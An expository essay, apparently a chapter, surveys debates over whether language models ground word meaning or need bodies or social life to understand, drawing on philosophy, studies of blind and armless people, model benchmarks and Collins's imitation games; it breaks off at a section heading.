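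The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world through a chain of causes, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. The second condition is needed to explain how representations can be wrong. Some cells in the visual system evolved to detect edges, so it is an error if they respond when there is no edge. Smoke without fire is not an error, because smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire.

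Language models seem to meet the first condition. People write about rain partly because it rains, so text carries information about rain, and training passes some of it on to the model. This connection is indirect, but as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in a later blog post, people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and diagrams. They acknowledge that a language model still differs substantially from a person because it depends on other people's reports for everything.

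To meet the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. This training often rewards accurate answers, so it tends to preserve an internal state that helps the model answer questions about Paris correctly. Because the accuracy of those answers depends on Paris itself, the state acquires the function of carrying information about the city. It can have this function even if the model sometimes gets things wrong.

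Human raters can reward only what they believe to be accurate, so training may select states that track raters' opinions rather than the world. If the raters all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would reward the model for saying so. But a child whose parents taught her the same mistake would still be talking about Australia, so occasional errors in teaching don't seem to stop words from referring to things. The concern is more serious where raters can't check the facts at all.

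Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text could be enough to attach meaning to words in some areas. People can describe a situation in a vast number of ways, so a model that tracks the situation needs to store less than one that memorises the descriptions. The Othello model is their best example. Later research found that it represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. But Othello has a small board and fixed rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't assume that models learn to track every subject people write about in the same way.

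### Would grounding of this kind matter?

Suppose engineers fill a new network with random numbers and, by chance, get an exact copy of a trained language model. The copy would give the same answers as the original, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say its states would refer to nothing, because no training had selected them. Even a little further training would begin to change this.

If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, no conversation could reveal whether a model is grounded, and grounding makes no difference to what a model can do. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't claiming that models understand anything. Their account answers the narrower question of whether a model's states can be about things, so someone could accept all of it and still think that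 a chatbot understands nothing.

Cojocariu (2026) objects more generally, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, that a theory of referential grounding is one more description in words, so it gives us a concept about grounding and not grounding itself. This is true of any theory, but a theory can be correct without doing what it describes, as a theory of digestion can be correct about what stomachs do without digesting anything. The important question is whether language models have the causal relations and history that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, and whether these are enough for grounding.

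Harnad thinks they aren't enough. In his reply he agrees that the problem is connecting words to their referents, but he says the speaker must be able to recognise and handle some of those referents herself. Someone had suggested to him that language models are grounded through other people's experience, as blind people learn about colour from the sighted. Harnad answered that blind people, and Helen Keller too, understand what others tell them because they have already grounded enough words in their own experience, which a chatbot has not done.

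Both sides accept that a person can talk about uranium without having seen any. They disagree about whether a speaker could learn everything she knows indirectly. Harnad's regress shows that the chain behind a word must make contact with the world somewhere, since words defined only by other words never would, but it doesn't show that the speaker must make that contact herself. The chain behind a chatbot's word "lemon" ends in lemons that other people have picked and tasted. Harnad therefore needs a further premise, that words can mean something to a speaker only if she has some direct contact with things. That premise may be true of understanding, but it is harder to defend as a condition on what a word refers to.

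Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that a body would be enough. Engineers could attach a language model to a robot and use it only to turn spoken requests into commands for a separate system that moves the arms. This would not change the model's training, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think its words would refer to nothing new. They are more interested in recent robots trained on vision, language and movement together, since training preserves some of the robots' internal states because they help actions succeed.

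### Do language models get round the problem?

Floridi and colleagues think that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it. People have already connected their words to the world by seeing and handling things and by holding one another accountable for what they say. A model trained on what they write can copy the patterns in it without making any such connections of its own. On this view, the model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" without learning the fact itself.

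They set this out with a diagram of two routes to a conclusion. A person can consult reliable writing and interpret it, or she can prompt a model and interpret its output. If h is her situation, meaning what she knows and wants to find out, the model's answer is sound when:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

P_human(h) is the set of claims she could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) is the set she draws from the model's answer. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. In one example, a model adds soil to a list of what photosynthesis needs, so its answer isn't sound. Floridi and colleagues count any such failure as a hallucination. They think hallucinations are unavoidable because a model can't check its words against the world.

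The formula is a useful way to define reliability, but it measures agreement with a source rather than contact with the world. In another of their examples, a user asks a customer-service chatbot for help with computer code. Correct advice would still count as a failure, because the company's documents don't cover programming. A person answering from memory could fail in the same way.

The diagram doesn't prove that models lack grounding either, because Floridi and colleagues assume the difference when they draw an arrow for experience from people to the world and none from the model. Anyone who agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière would draw it differently. Floridi and colleagues reply to them that if a model's states track the world, they do so only through connections that human authors made. But a historian's knowledge of Julius Caesar also depends entirely on what other people wrote,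 and she can still refer to him. Floridi and colleagues could answer, as Harnad does, that she has grounded other words for herself.

They go further than Harnad in discussing machines with cameras and limbs. They argue that a picture is a representation people made with a device, and that even a robot only processes data from its sensors instead of experiencing the world. But human brains also work with signals from the eyes and skin. If those signals ground a person's words but sensor data doesn't ground a robot's, the difference must lie in something like conscious experience or membership of a community. Their argument therefore gives little support to the view that a machine needs a body, since it implies that current robots would still not attach meaning to words.

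In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), Reto Gubelmann argues that the symbol grounding problem doesn't apply to language models. The problem assumes that words need a link to things before they can mean anything. Gubelmann prefers a view drawn from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that a word's meaning lies in its use according to shared norms, so there is no missing link to supply. Floridi and colleagues reply that people use language models within practices governed by such norms, but the models don't take part in them because nobody can hold a model responsible for a claim. If so, the obstacle for a text-trained machine is its lack of social standing rather than its lack of a body.

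### Does intelligence require grounding but not a body?

In January 2026 Ma and Narayanan tried to separate grounding from embodiment. They examine five published definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, and argue that an agent with four properties would satisfy all of them. They then explain how a program with no body could have each one:

| Property | Does it need grounding? | How a program could have it |
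|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes, to make some situations better than others | A goal whose success depends on the program's surroundings |
| Prediction | No | Learning statistical patterns, as language models do |
| Understanding of causes | Yes | Acting in a digital environment with consistent rules and observing the results |
| Learning from experience | Yes, to tell good results from bad | Trial and error, as in programs that learn chess or Go |

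In one thought experiment, a language model has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It keeps notes in files, writes its own software tools and browses the internet. A human helper transfers money and gets the model past websites that block bots, but acts only on the model's instructions. The model might charge to fix other people's code, compare how much each kind of work earns and do more of whatever pays best.

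The argument supports the claim that intelligence doesn't require a body better than the claim that it requires grounding. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and a program without a body could have all four, then intelligence doesn't require a body. But to show that intelligence requires grounding, Ma and Narayanan would have to prove that nothing could be intelligent without the properties that depend on grounding. They argue that prediction alone would not meet any of the five definitions, which leaves open whether some other combination of abilities could meet one of them without grounding.

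The answer also depends heavily on how the argument defines embodiment. Embodiment here means being present in physical space, and a program isn't embodied merely because it runs on a computer, since the same program could run on different hardware. A broader definition that counts simulated bodies could change the answer. A critic could also say that the imaginary agent in this argument borrows a body when it gets a person to act for it.

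Ma and Narayanan's idea of grounding is easier to achieve than Harnad's. They require symbols to have consistent values that depend on something outside the symbols, but they allow that something to be digital. A chess program's estimate of its position might qualify, because winning depends on the rules of the game and not on the estimate. Harnad would want the program to recognise and pick up a chess piece. So they can agree with Harnad that grounding is necessary but disagree about what it is. They take no side on whether text alone can ground meaning, because they think their argument works either way.

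Ma and Narayanan also leave physical intuition, such as a feel for how a full glass will tip, out of their definition of intelligence. They suggest that a program could learn some of it from images and sound, but that having a body may be the only practical way to learn it, and they expect artificial intelligence to arise first in machines with bodies. Someone who thinks that understanding a word like "fragile" requires physical intuition could therefore accept most of what they say and still conclude that, in practice, a machine needs a body to understand the word. They acknowledge that other definitions could lead to different conclusions.

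## How much do people and models know about what they have never sensed or done?

Ma and Narayanan suspect that having a body may be the only practical way to learn how a full glass will tip. Researchers can't take away someone's body to see what she would still understand, but psychologists have studied what people born blind or without arms know about things they have never seen or movements they have never made. Other researchers have tested language models with similar questions, models whose only information about tastes and smells comes from what people have written.

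### The theory of embodied simulation

Many of these studies test embodied simulation, the theory that people understand words and actions by reusing the brain's systems for perception and movement. On this theory, people who read about an egg in a frying pan partly see a broken egg, and people who watch a guitarist mentally rehearse the same hand movements.

Weiskopf's *Embodied cognition and linguistic comprehension* describes the main experiments on language. In one, people read a sentence and then decided whether it had mentioned the object in a picture. After reading about an egg in a skillet, they responded faster to a picture of a broken egg than to a picture of a whole one. In another, people moved a hand towards or away from themselves to press a button showing that a sentence made sense. After "Andy delivered the pizza to you", they were faster when the movement was towards themselves.

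Weiskopf accepts these results but doubts that they show what understanding is. The image of a broken egg might come to mind because the reader has already understood the sentence, just as her mouth might water after she has understood a menu. He also suggests that the brain could use one abstract code for both the meanings of sentences and intentions to act, which would explain the result with the button without simulation. To find out whether simulation is necessary, researchers need to study people who can't do it.

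The neuroscientist Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues based one version of the theory, the direct-matching hypothesis, on studies of monkeys' brains. They proposed that an observer's brain translates the movements she sees into commands for the same parts of her own body, and that she recognises the action because she knows what she would be doing if she moved like that. Someone born without arms has never made arm movements and probably has no commands for them, so the hypothesis predicts that she will find it harder to recognise what other people do with their arms.

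### People born without arms

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested this prediction in eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened arms. Despite some variation, these participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm movements as efficiently as other people did. Both groups also tended to see a moving arm as slightly further along than it was, unless that further position would have been awkward for a human body. Researchers had treated this bias as a sign of simulation, but the participants born without typical arms couldn't simulate the movement.

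The 2016 study included only five people without typical arms. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) added three more and compared all eight with the 27 people in the original comparison group. Participants watched an actress mime 20 actions, such as playing the guitar. They first saw a third of a second of each mime, then longer and longer versions. The people without typical arms needed a median of 4.3 versions to name the action, and the comparison group needed 4.7.

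The participants then watched films that showed only 12 dots of light on an actor's head and main joints. This time, the seven who had legs did worse than the comparison group on arm actions, recognising a median of 10 out of 20 compared with 14. On other actions, such as moonwalking, they recognised 18 out of 20 compared with 17. The eighth, who was born without arms or legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. All eight recognised almost all of the same arm actions in ordinary video, so the actions weren't unfamiliar.

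Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded in 2016 that people could manage without simulation even when the image was very poor. They now think simulation helps when ordinary recognition fails, much as lip-reading helps in a noisy room. The evidence is modest, because they tested only eight people, three of them over a video link, and the participants' bodies differed a good deal (one had working hands just below her shoulders).

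People born without arms might also have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate. Vannuscorps and Caramazza doubt this, partly because of a patient, J.R., who lost much of his ability to perform actions over three years as the parts of his brain that control movement deteriorated. He could still recognise actions as quickly and accurately as other people. Even if the participants born without arms did compensate, their results show that a brain can recognise actions without simulating them. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* makes the same point about people whose faces have been paralysed since birth. Some of them recognise expressions efficiently, which shows that people can do so without motor simulation, but not how most people do it.

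### What blind people know about animals

The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might suppose that "yellow" described their texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested blind people's knowledge of facts that sighted people usually learn by looking. They recruited 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people, 20 in person and 35 online.

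On average, blind and sighted participants ranked animals by size in nearly the same order. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones ranked elephants above rhinos. But blind people made fewer fine distinctions, and only the sighted groups consistently ranked bears above cows.

Participants also sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The table shows the average correlation between one person's piles and those of the sighted group, where 1 would be a perfect match. The last column measures how briefly and consistently sighted people described their piles, with higher scores for features that are easier to describe:

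| Feature | Sighted person with sighted group | Blind person with sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The difference for shape is small enough to be due to chance, but the difference for colour is large. Colour is the easiest of the three to describe, so if blind people mainly learned by remembering what sighted people told them, they should have done best on colour.

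Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not its colour. Blind participants made mistakes that fit this explanation. Half thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference sometimes worked better than sight. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, but most sighted participants said that sharks have skin, because the scales are too fine to see easily.

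The result on colour has other possible explanations. People may not talk about animals' colours enough for a listener to learn them. *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* (Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019), a reply to Kim and colleagues, argues that what sighted people say is little help in learning the typical colours of animals. If so, blind people might still learn these colours from words if sighted people mentioned them more. Locke suggested another explanation, that a blind person can connect "round" to things she has touched but has nothing to connect to "white". Kim and colleagues can't rule this out, although they cite evidence that blind adults know orange is more like red than like blue.

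People who lack one sense can still learn through the others. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out that people can learn about size and shape by touch as well as by sight. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind people used gestures less often than sighted people to represent animals, but about as often for objects that people can handle, such as bananas. The blind participants in these studies also had bodies and could ask sighted people about things they couldn't see. The people born without arms could see, and they too had spent their lives among other people.

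These studies show that people can understand a great deal without one particular sense or limb, but not that they could do without all of them, since the remaining ones may compensate for the one that is missing. Language models are a better test of understanding without any senses or limbs, though they have read far more than any person could.

### How well do models match words to the senses?

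Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, asked four OpenAI models how strongly each of 3,611 English words evokes six senses. One was interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body, such as hunger. The models followed the same instructions as people in an earlier survey. The table shows how closely their ratings correlated with people's, and how closely two random groups of ten people agreed with each other:

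| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.535 | 0.627 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.781 |
| Taste | 0.387 | 0.401 | 0.474 | 0.479 | 0.474 |
| Touch | −0.098 | 0.376 | 0.697 | 0.604 | 0.757 |
| Interoception | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.660 | 0.725 | 0.707 |
| Smell | 0.257 | 0.454 | 0.574 | 0.575 | 0.562 |
| Sight | 0.360 | 0.332 | 0.690 | 0.439 | 0.696 |

GPT-4's ratings of taste and smell agreed with people's as well as people's ratings agreed with each other, although it has no tongue or nose. GPT-4o can process sound and video as well as text and images, but it did worse than GPT-4 on sight and touch. The extra kinds of input didn't bring its ratings closer to people's overall, though OpenAI hasn't published enough about the two models to rule out other reasons for the difference.

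The comparison with people slightly favors the models, because an average over all the human raters is less noisy than an average over ten and so is easier to match. The models also tended to give higher ratings than people and to spread them over more senses. For example, GPT-4o rated the taste of "teatime" 4.4 out of 5, while people rated it 2.67.

These ratings also test only part of what people know through their senses. Someone born without a sense of smell could learn from conversation that coffee smells strong, and rate it correctly, without knowing what coffee smells like.

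*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) describes a related 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that models' ratings of words matched people's closely on features that don't involve the senses or movement, but less closely on features that do. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, think such comparisons can help distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn by sensing and moving. If a model can learn something from text alone, the text contains that information, even if people usually get it in another way.

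Some of the models' difficulty may also be easy to fix. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study by Wu and colleagues, who substantially improved models' sensory ratings by fine-tuning the models on a sample of human ratings. This training added reports of human experience but didn't give the models any sensory experience.

### Does training on pictures help?

To find out what pictures add, researchers can compare a text-only model with a version that engineers have trained further on images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, did this as part of a study of 30 models. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people could answer by imagining a sight, sound or other sensation. One asked whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. The models had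 to answer from the words alone:

| Text-only model | Score | Version trained on pictures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.25% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.64% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.96% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.36% | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 51.00% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 62.32% | Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct | 63.89% |

The picture-trained versions scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for a group of seven graduate students.

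Claude scored 92% on questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, compared with 88% for the students, but it scored 60% on visual questions, compared with their 85%. If models failed mainly because they lacked the relevant sense, we would expect them to do especially badly on questions about taste and smell.

The type of question probably matters more. Many of the visual questions required spatial reasoning, such as working out which way a shape points after a turn, while a typical question about taste asked which food is least likely to be bitter. People often write about bitter food but have less reason to write about the height of their elbows. A blind person can answer a question about elbow height just as well as a sighted person by putting her hands behind her back, which saves her some difficult reasoning.

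Further training on some of the questions raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the rest from 58% to 79%, without giving it any new senses. It still scored only 67% on the three hardest kinds of spatial question, where people scored 91%, and similar training didn't significantly improve the Qwen2 models. The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The study also doesn't show that sight is useless to a machine. Captioned still images leave out most of what people learn by walking around an object or picking it up. Yang and colleagues suggest that video, touch sensors and practice in real or simulated environments might help more.

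### What comes to mind first

Models can have the same knowledge as people and still differ in what they mention. Chlapanis and colleagues gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, a task that psychologists had already given to people. The task was to list four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model then sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and associations between words.

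Chlapanis and colleagues measured how often each noun produced answers in each category, then compared the models' pattern with people's. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, while they estimated that two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In a second experiment with 236 abstract words, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Models listed more word associations and fewer emotions than people did, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. The models also resembled each other more than they resembled people.

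The models did much better when researchers asked them directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly each word relates to colour, emotion or morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better. The models seem to know a good deal about how words relate to feelings and the senses, but when they answer freely, they don't use this knowledge as people do.

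This is better evidence than the five-minute Turing tests for Robert French's view that a machine's associations would reveal that it isn't human. Turney's program had matched French's answers about "Flugly", but these much more capable models failed to reproduce people's associations for hundreds of words.

However, someone can understand a concept without sharing other people's associations with it. A lawyer asked about justice might list courts and statutes, while a child might recall her anger when a referee cheated her team. We wouldn't conclude that the lawyer doesn't know what justice is. Developers also train models to give informative answers, which may make the models more likely to offer something like a definition than to describe a feeling.

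### Understanding and motor skill

Having a model control a robot tests whether it can act on what it knows, but a failure can come from either the model or the robot's motors. Suppose a language model controls a robot arm, and someone asks it to put an egg in a bowl. If the model tells the arm to squeeze as hard as it can, the model probably doesn't understand how fragile eggs are. If it tells the arm to grip gently but the motors squeeze too hard, the model may understand eggs perfectly well. The egg breaks in both cases, so a researcher who only counted broken eggs couldn't tell which had happened.

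The researcher could separate them by reading the model's instructions, or by asking a person with steady hands to carry them out. If the person followed the instructions exactly and still broke the egg, the plan would be at fault. She would also have to check what the model knew about the scene. It might have chosen a firm grip because faulty camera software had labeled the egg a golf ball.

Success at a task can also mislead us about whether a system understands it. A packing machine may move thousands of eggs without breaking any, but only because engineers set its grip in advance. The same machine might crush a ripe peach. To show understanding, a system would have to adjust its grip for fragile things it hadn't handled before.

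Vannuscorps and Caramazza's participants show that people can also understand an action without the skill to perform it. Most of them could never have played a guitar in the usual way, but they recognised a mime of it as easily as anyone else. They may not have known how it feels to press the strings. Someone could insist that this knowledge is part of fully understanding guitar playing, but then many concertgoers don't fully understand it either.

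### In what sense might a body be required?

The results from people born without arms are evidence against the claim that understanding an action means simulating it with the same part of the body. When these people watch hand actions, their brains activate areas that control the mouth and legs, so they might be simulating the actions with those parts instead. Vannuscorps and Caramazza think that this activation happens only after they have recognised the action, so it can't explain how they recognise it.

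None of these studies can refute the broader claim that having some kind of body is part of what understanding is. Every human participant had a body. The models didn't, but anyone who accepts the claim will say that the models gave correct answers without understanding. Higher scores wouldn't change that, so the dispute would have to be settled by philosophical argument.

The studies are better evidence about whether a learner needs a body to acquire this knowledge. Language contains a lot of information about how things look, feel and smell, and a learner can infer more from it than anyone has stated. For example, a learner that reads that herons are birds and that birds have feathers can work out that herons have feathers. But the models relied on text by writers with bodies, so the results suggest only that the learner itself can acquire much of this knowledge without a body.

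These results are most relevant to whether a body is needed in practice. Both blind people and language models know a great deal about things they haven't experienced, but they miss some of the details, such as whether bears are larger than cows or where your elbows go when your hands are behind your back. A body with all its senses makes such things easy to learn. Reading can replace some of that experience, but models needed an enormous amount of text to learn this much. If later models learn the missing details without bodies, the case that a body is needed in practice will be weaker.

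## Does understanding require taking part in social life?

The blind people and the people born without arms in those studies had all grown up among other people, so a learner may need social contact more than a particular body. Some philosophers go further and argue that words have meaning only because a community upholds standards for using them. On that view, a machine outside every community couldn't understand anything it said.

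### Following a rule

Wittgenstein imagined a teacher who trains a pupil to count in twos. The pupil gets everything right up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit the rule "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that" just as well as they fit "add 2". The teacher can explain the rule in words, but the pupil might interpret those words in an unusual way too.

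The pupil can't check his answer of 1,004 by asking himself whether it seems right, because it does seem right to him. If that were enough, following a rule would be no different from thinking he was following it. On one reading of Wittgenstein, 1,004 is a mistake because people who have learned arithmetic agree on 1,002 and correct anyone who writes something else. Collins and Evans (2015) base their work in *Expertise Revisited I* on a sociological reading of this kind, which they say only a minority of philosophers have accepted.

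Other readers think a rule needs a regular practice, which one person could keep up alone. A castaway who cuts a notch in a stick every morning can realise that he forgot yesterday's and add it, with nobody there to correct him. He probably learned to count from other people, but he doesn't seem to need them to keep counting.

### Giving and asking for reasons

The philosopher Robert Brandom gives a different account of what a community contributes. A parrot could learn to squawk "That's red" whenever it saw something red. A child who says the same thing also commits herself to the claim that the thing is coloured and not green, and other people can ask her how she knows. They keep track of what she has committed herself to and whether she has good reasons for it, and she does the same for them. For Brandom, words get their meaning from their role in this practice.

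Language models can do much of what the practice Brandom describes requires. They can tell a user that red things are coloured, give reasons for a claim and withdraw it after a counterexample. But the practice also requires speakers to take responsibility for what they say, and Floridi and colleagues argued that nobody can hold a model responsible for a claim.

Trainers and users often correct models, but being corrected isn't enough to make something a member of a community. An engineer can also correct a thermostat that reads two degrees too high. Much of a model's training is like this, because it adjusts the model's parameters without giving it a reason. A user's correction can be more like a conversation between people. If the user says that the model has counted a train fare twice, the model can check the sum and either agree or explain why the user is wrong. A model that gave in to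 every objection would be responding to pressure rather than reasons. Researchers could test for this by mixing sound objections with unsound ones.

Even a model that passed would have little to lose by being wrong, and it might not remember the conversation afterwards. But understanding doesn't seem to require lasting responsibility for what one says. A woman with severe amnesia can give reasons and accept corrections during a conversation, and she plainly understands her own words.

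Brandom's account is more convincing about what it takes to make a claim or a promise than about what it takes to understand one. Suppose a model understands only if people treat it as answerable for its claims. If one office treated a model as a colleague and another used an exact copy to finish sentences, only the first model could understand English, which would be odd. It would be less odd if only the first could make a promise, since whether a signature binds a company also depends on the signer's position.

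### Dreyfus, Collins and Madeleine

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1967 that computers need bodies to be intelligent. He thought a lion wouldn't share our concept of a chair, because its knees don't bend as ours do and it doesn't live as we do. The sociologist Harry Collins replied that Dreyfus had confused individuals with communities. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) argues that a language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, but that an individual can learn it without such a body. If a lion cub could talk and grew up among people, it would learn about chairs from those who sit on them. Most of us similarly understand what germs are without ever having scrubbed our hands before an operation.

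The best-known case in this dispute is Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth and couldn't do simple tasks for herself, but Sacks said she was completely fluent. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat attributed this to her long conversations with her carers and concluded that a computer wouldn't need a human-like body either. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger answered that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back. Collins thought it more important that she had needed so little of a body to become fluent.

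Madeleine's case is good evidence that a person can learn a language without using her eyes or hands, but not that something with no body could. Collins and Evans also warn that Sacks's account is not a reliable source on this question, because he wrote it for a different purpose.

Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, concedes that he agreed with Lenat too quickly. Cats and dogs often grow up in human families, surrounded by conversation, but never become fluent. Madeleine could benefit from conversation because she had a human brain, which had evolved along with human bodies. She also had what Collins calls a generalised body, with a sense of movement, gravity, and up and down. A computer has neither such a brain nor such a body. But nobody has said how many of these senses a creature could lose before it could no longer understand, and Collins thinks people who consider such a body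 necessary still have to show why.

Dreyfus's view also implies, as he accepted, that a sports coach can't be any good without having played at the highest level. But successful coaches and managers often can't do the jobs of the people they direct. This counts against the claim that understanding an activity requires doing it, but not against the claim that understanding requires a body of some kind, since even a coach who has never played tennis has run and thrown things.

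### Passing for someone else

Collins uses the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to speak a group's language fluently without sharing its practices. He acquired it by spending years with physicists who were building gravitational-wave detectors. In 2000 he argued with the project's director, Barry Barish, who was confident that lessons from a 40-metre prototype would carry over to detectors 4 kilometres long. Collins asked whether running the larger machines in a different configuration might create noise that the prototype had never shown. Barish agreed that it might, though he expected only tedious technical problems. Collins had never built a detector, but he asked a question that would have been sensible coming from a physicist.

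Collins and Evans propose that, with enough immersion, someone like this could in principle become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They call this the strong interactional hypothesis. To investigate it, they use a version of the party game that inspired the Turing test. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*, describe the basic design:

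1. A judge and one of the other players belong to the same group, such as people who can see.
2. A third player, the pretender, belongs to a different group and tries to pass as a member of theirs.
3. The judge types questions, usually six to eight, that only a member of the group should be able to answer well.
4. The judge reads both players' answers and decides which player is pretending.

They score the results as follows:

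pass rate = 1 − (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses, including "don't know"

The pass rate is 100% if judges are right half the time, because they can't tell the players apart, and 0% if they are always right.

In one experiment, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and judges couldn't distinguish them from people who did, according to Cardiff researchers quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). The researchers attributed this to a lifetime of hearing others talk about colours. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) adds that people without such immersion in a group's language could be told apart from its members.

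A later study compared blind people who pretended to see with sighted people who pretended to be blind. The pass rate was 86% for the blind pretenders and 13% for the sighted ones. If no judge answered "don't know", judges were right about 57% of the time in the first case and 94% in the second. Collins and colleagues say the difference arises because blind people constantly hear sighted people talk, while sighted people rarely hear blind people discuss blindness.

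In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) point out that some participants in the earlier blindness study played several roles, but the analysis treated their results as independent. They asked blind and sighted people to describe how they would cross a street, once honestly and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Other people then judged the descriptions one at a time. The judges included sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around and sighted people who had little contact with blind people. This study also found evidence that people can pick up a group's unspoken knowledge by spending time with its members.

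Collins also took a test in which nine gravitational-wave physicists compared his answers to technical questions with a real physicist's. Seven couldn't tell which were which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. But the rules banned mathematical questions, and the researchers edited the answers to remove obvious differences in style.

These games show that people can learn a lot from immersion in a group's talk, though a few questions may miss gaps in what they know. The blind participants in Kim and colleagues' study sorted animals by colour very differently from sighted people, so a judge who asked which animals share a colour might have identified them as blind. All the pretenders also had human bodies and years of conversation, so the games can't show which of these a machine could do without.

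### Can a machine be immersed in a language?

Collins has long held that computers can't be intelligent because they can't be socialised. In 2020 he gave the example of translating "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too big" into French. The translator has to know whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase, and Collins thought computers still couldn't do this. Current language models can translate the sentence, but this example is so well known that a new one would be a better test.

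The success of language models is awkward for Collins because he prefers to define understanding by performance in an imitation game, not by what happens inside the player. GPT-4.5 has passed for a person in five-minute conversations. Collins could fairly answer that his games are harder, because the judges are members of the group and ask about its practices. But if a model passed as a gravitational-wave physicist under the rules he faced, he would have to accept that it understood the field or give up his definition.

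Collins could still argue that reading is a poor substitute for spending time with people. In the 1970s he studied scientists trying to build a new kind of laser. They had detailed published instructions, but nobody succeeded without spending time with people who had already built one. This shows that written instructions can leave out something important. But making a laser work is a practical skill, and he also says that people can understand a practice without being able to carry it out.

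Collins and Evans also suspect that a group's language would decay if its speakers lost touch with the people who do the work. If they are right, a model could still learn to talk about surgery from surgeons' writing, but a community of models that learned only from each other might gradually start talking nonsense. That would show that the community needed surgeons, not that each model had to take part in their lives.

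### Live speakers and recordings

Human infants seem to need company to learn some parts of a language. By about nine months, babies who have heard only English lose the ability to distinguish certain sounds in Mandarin. In 2003 the psychologists Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu reported an attempt to restore it. *The Developing Social Brain* explains that they divided nine-month-old American babies into three groups. A Mandarin speaker played with the first group and read to them, the second group watched films of the speaker, and the third heard her through headphones.

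After 12 sessions, only the babies who had met the speaker in person could distinguish the Mandarin sounds, according to *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*. The other babies had heard recordings of Mandarin, so hearing the sounds was evidently not enough. A live speaker can respond to a baby and hold her attention, and either might have made the difference.

The result doesn't apply to everything infants learn. The same paper describes earlier research in which babies got better at telling apart faces of another race after watching videos every day for three weeks. Other babies became sensitive to foreign musical rhythms by listening to a CD at home while their parents did other things.

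Kuhl and her colleagues tested whether babies could hear a difference between sounds, which is much less than understanding words. Their experiment was also only about acquiring a language. If one of these babies grew up fluent in Mandarin and was then stranded alone on an island, she would still understand it. The experiment also doesn't show that a machine would need a live teacher, because a program that processes every word it receives doesn't need anyone to hold its attention.

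### Small models with teachers
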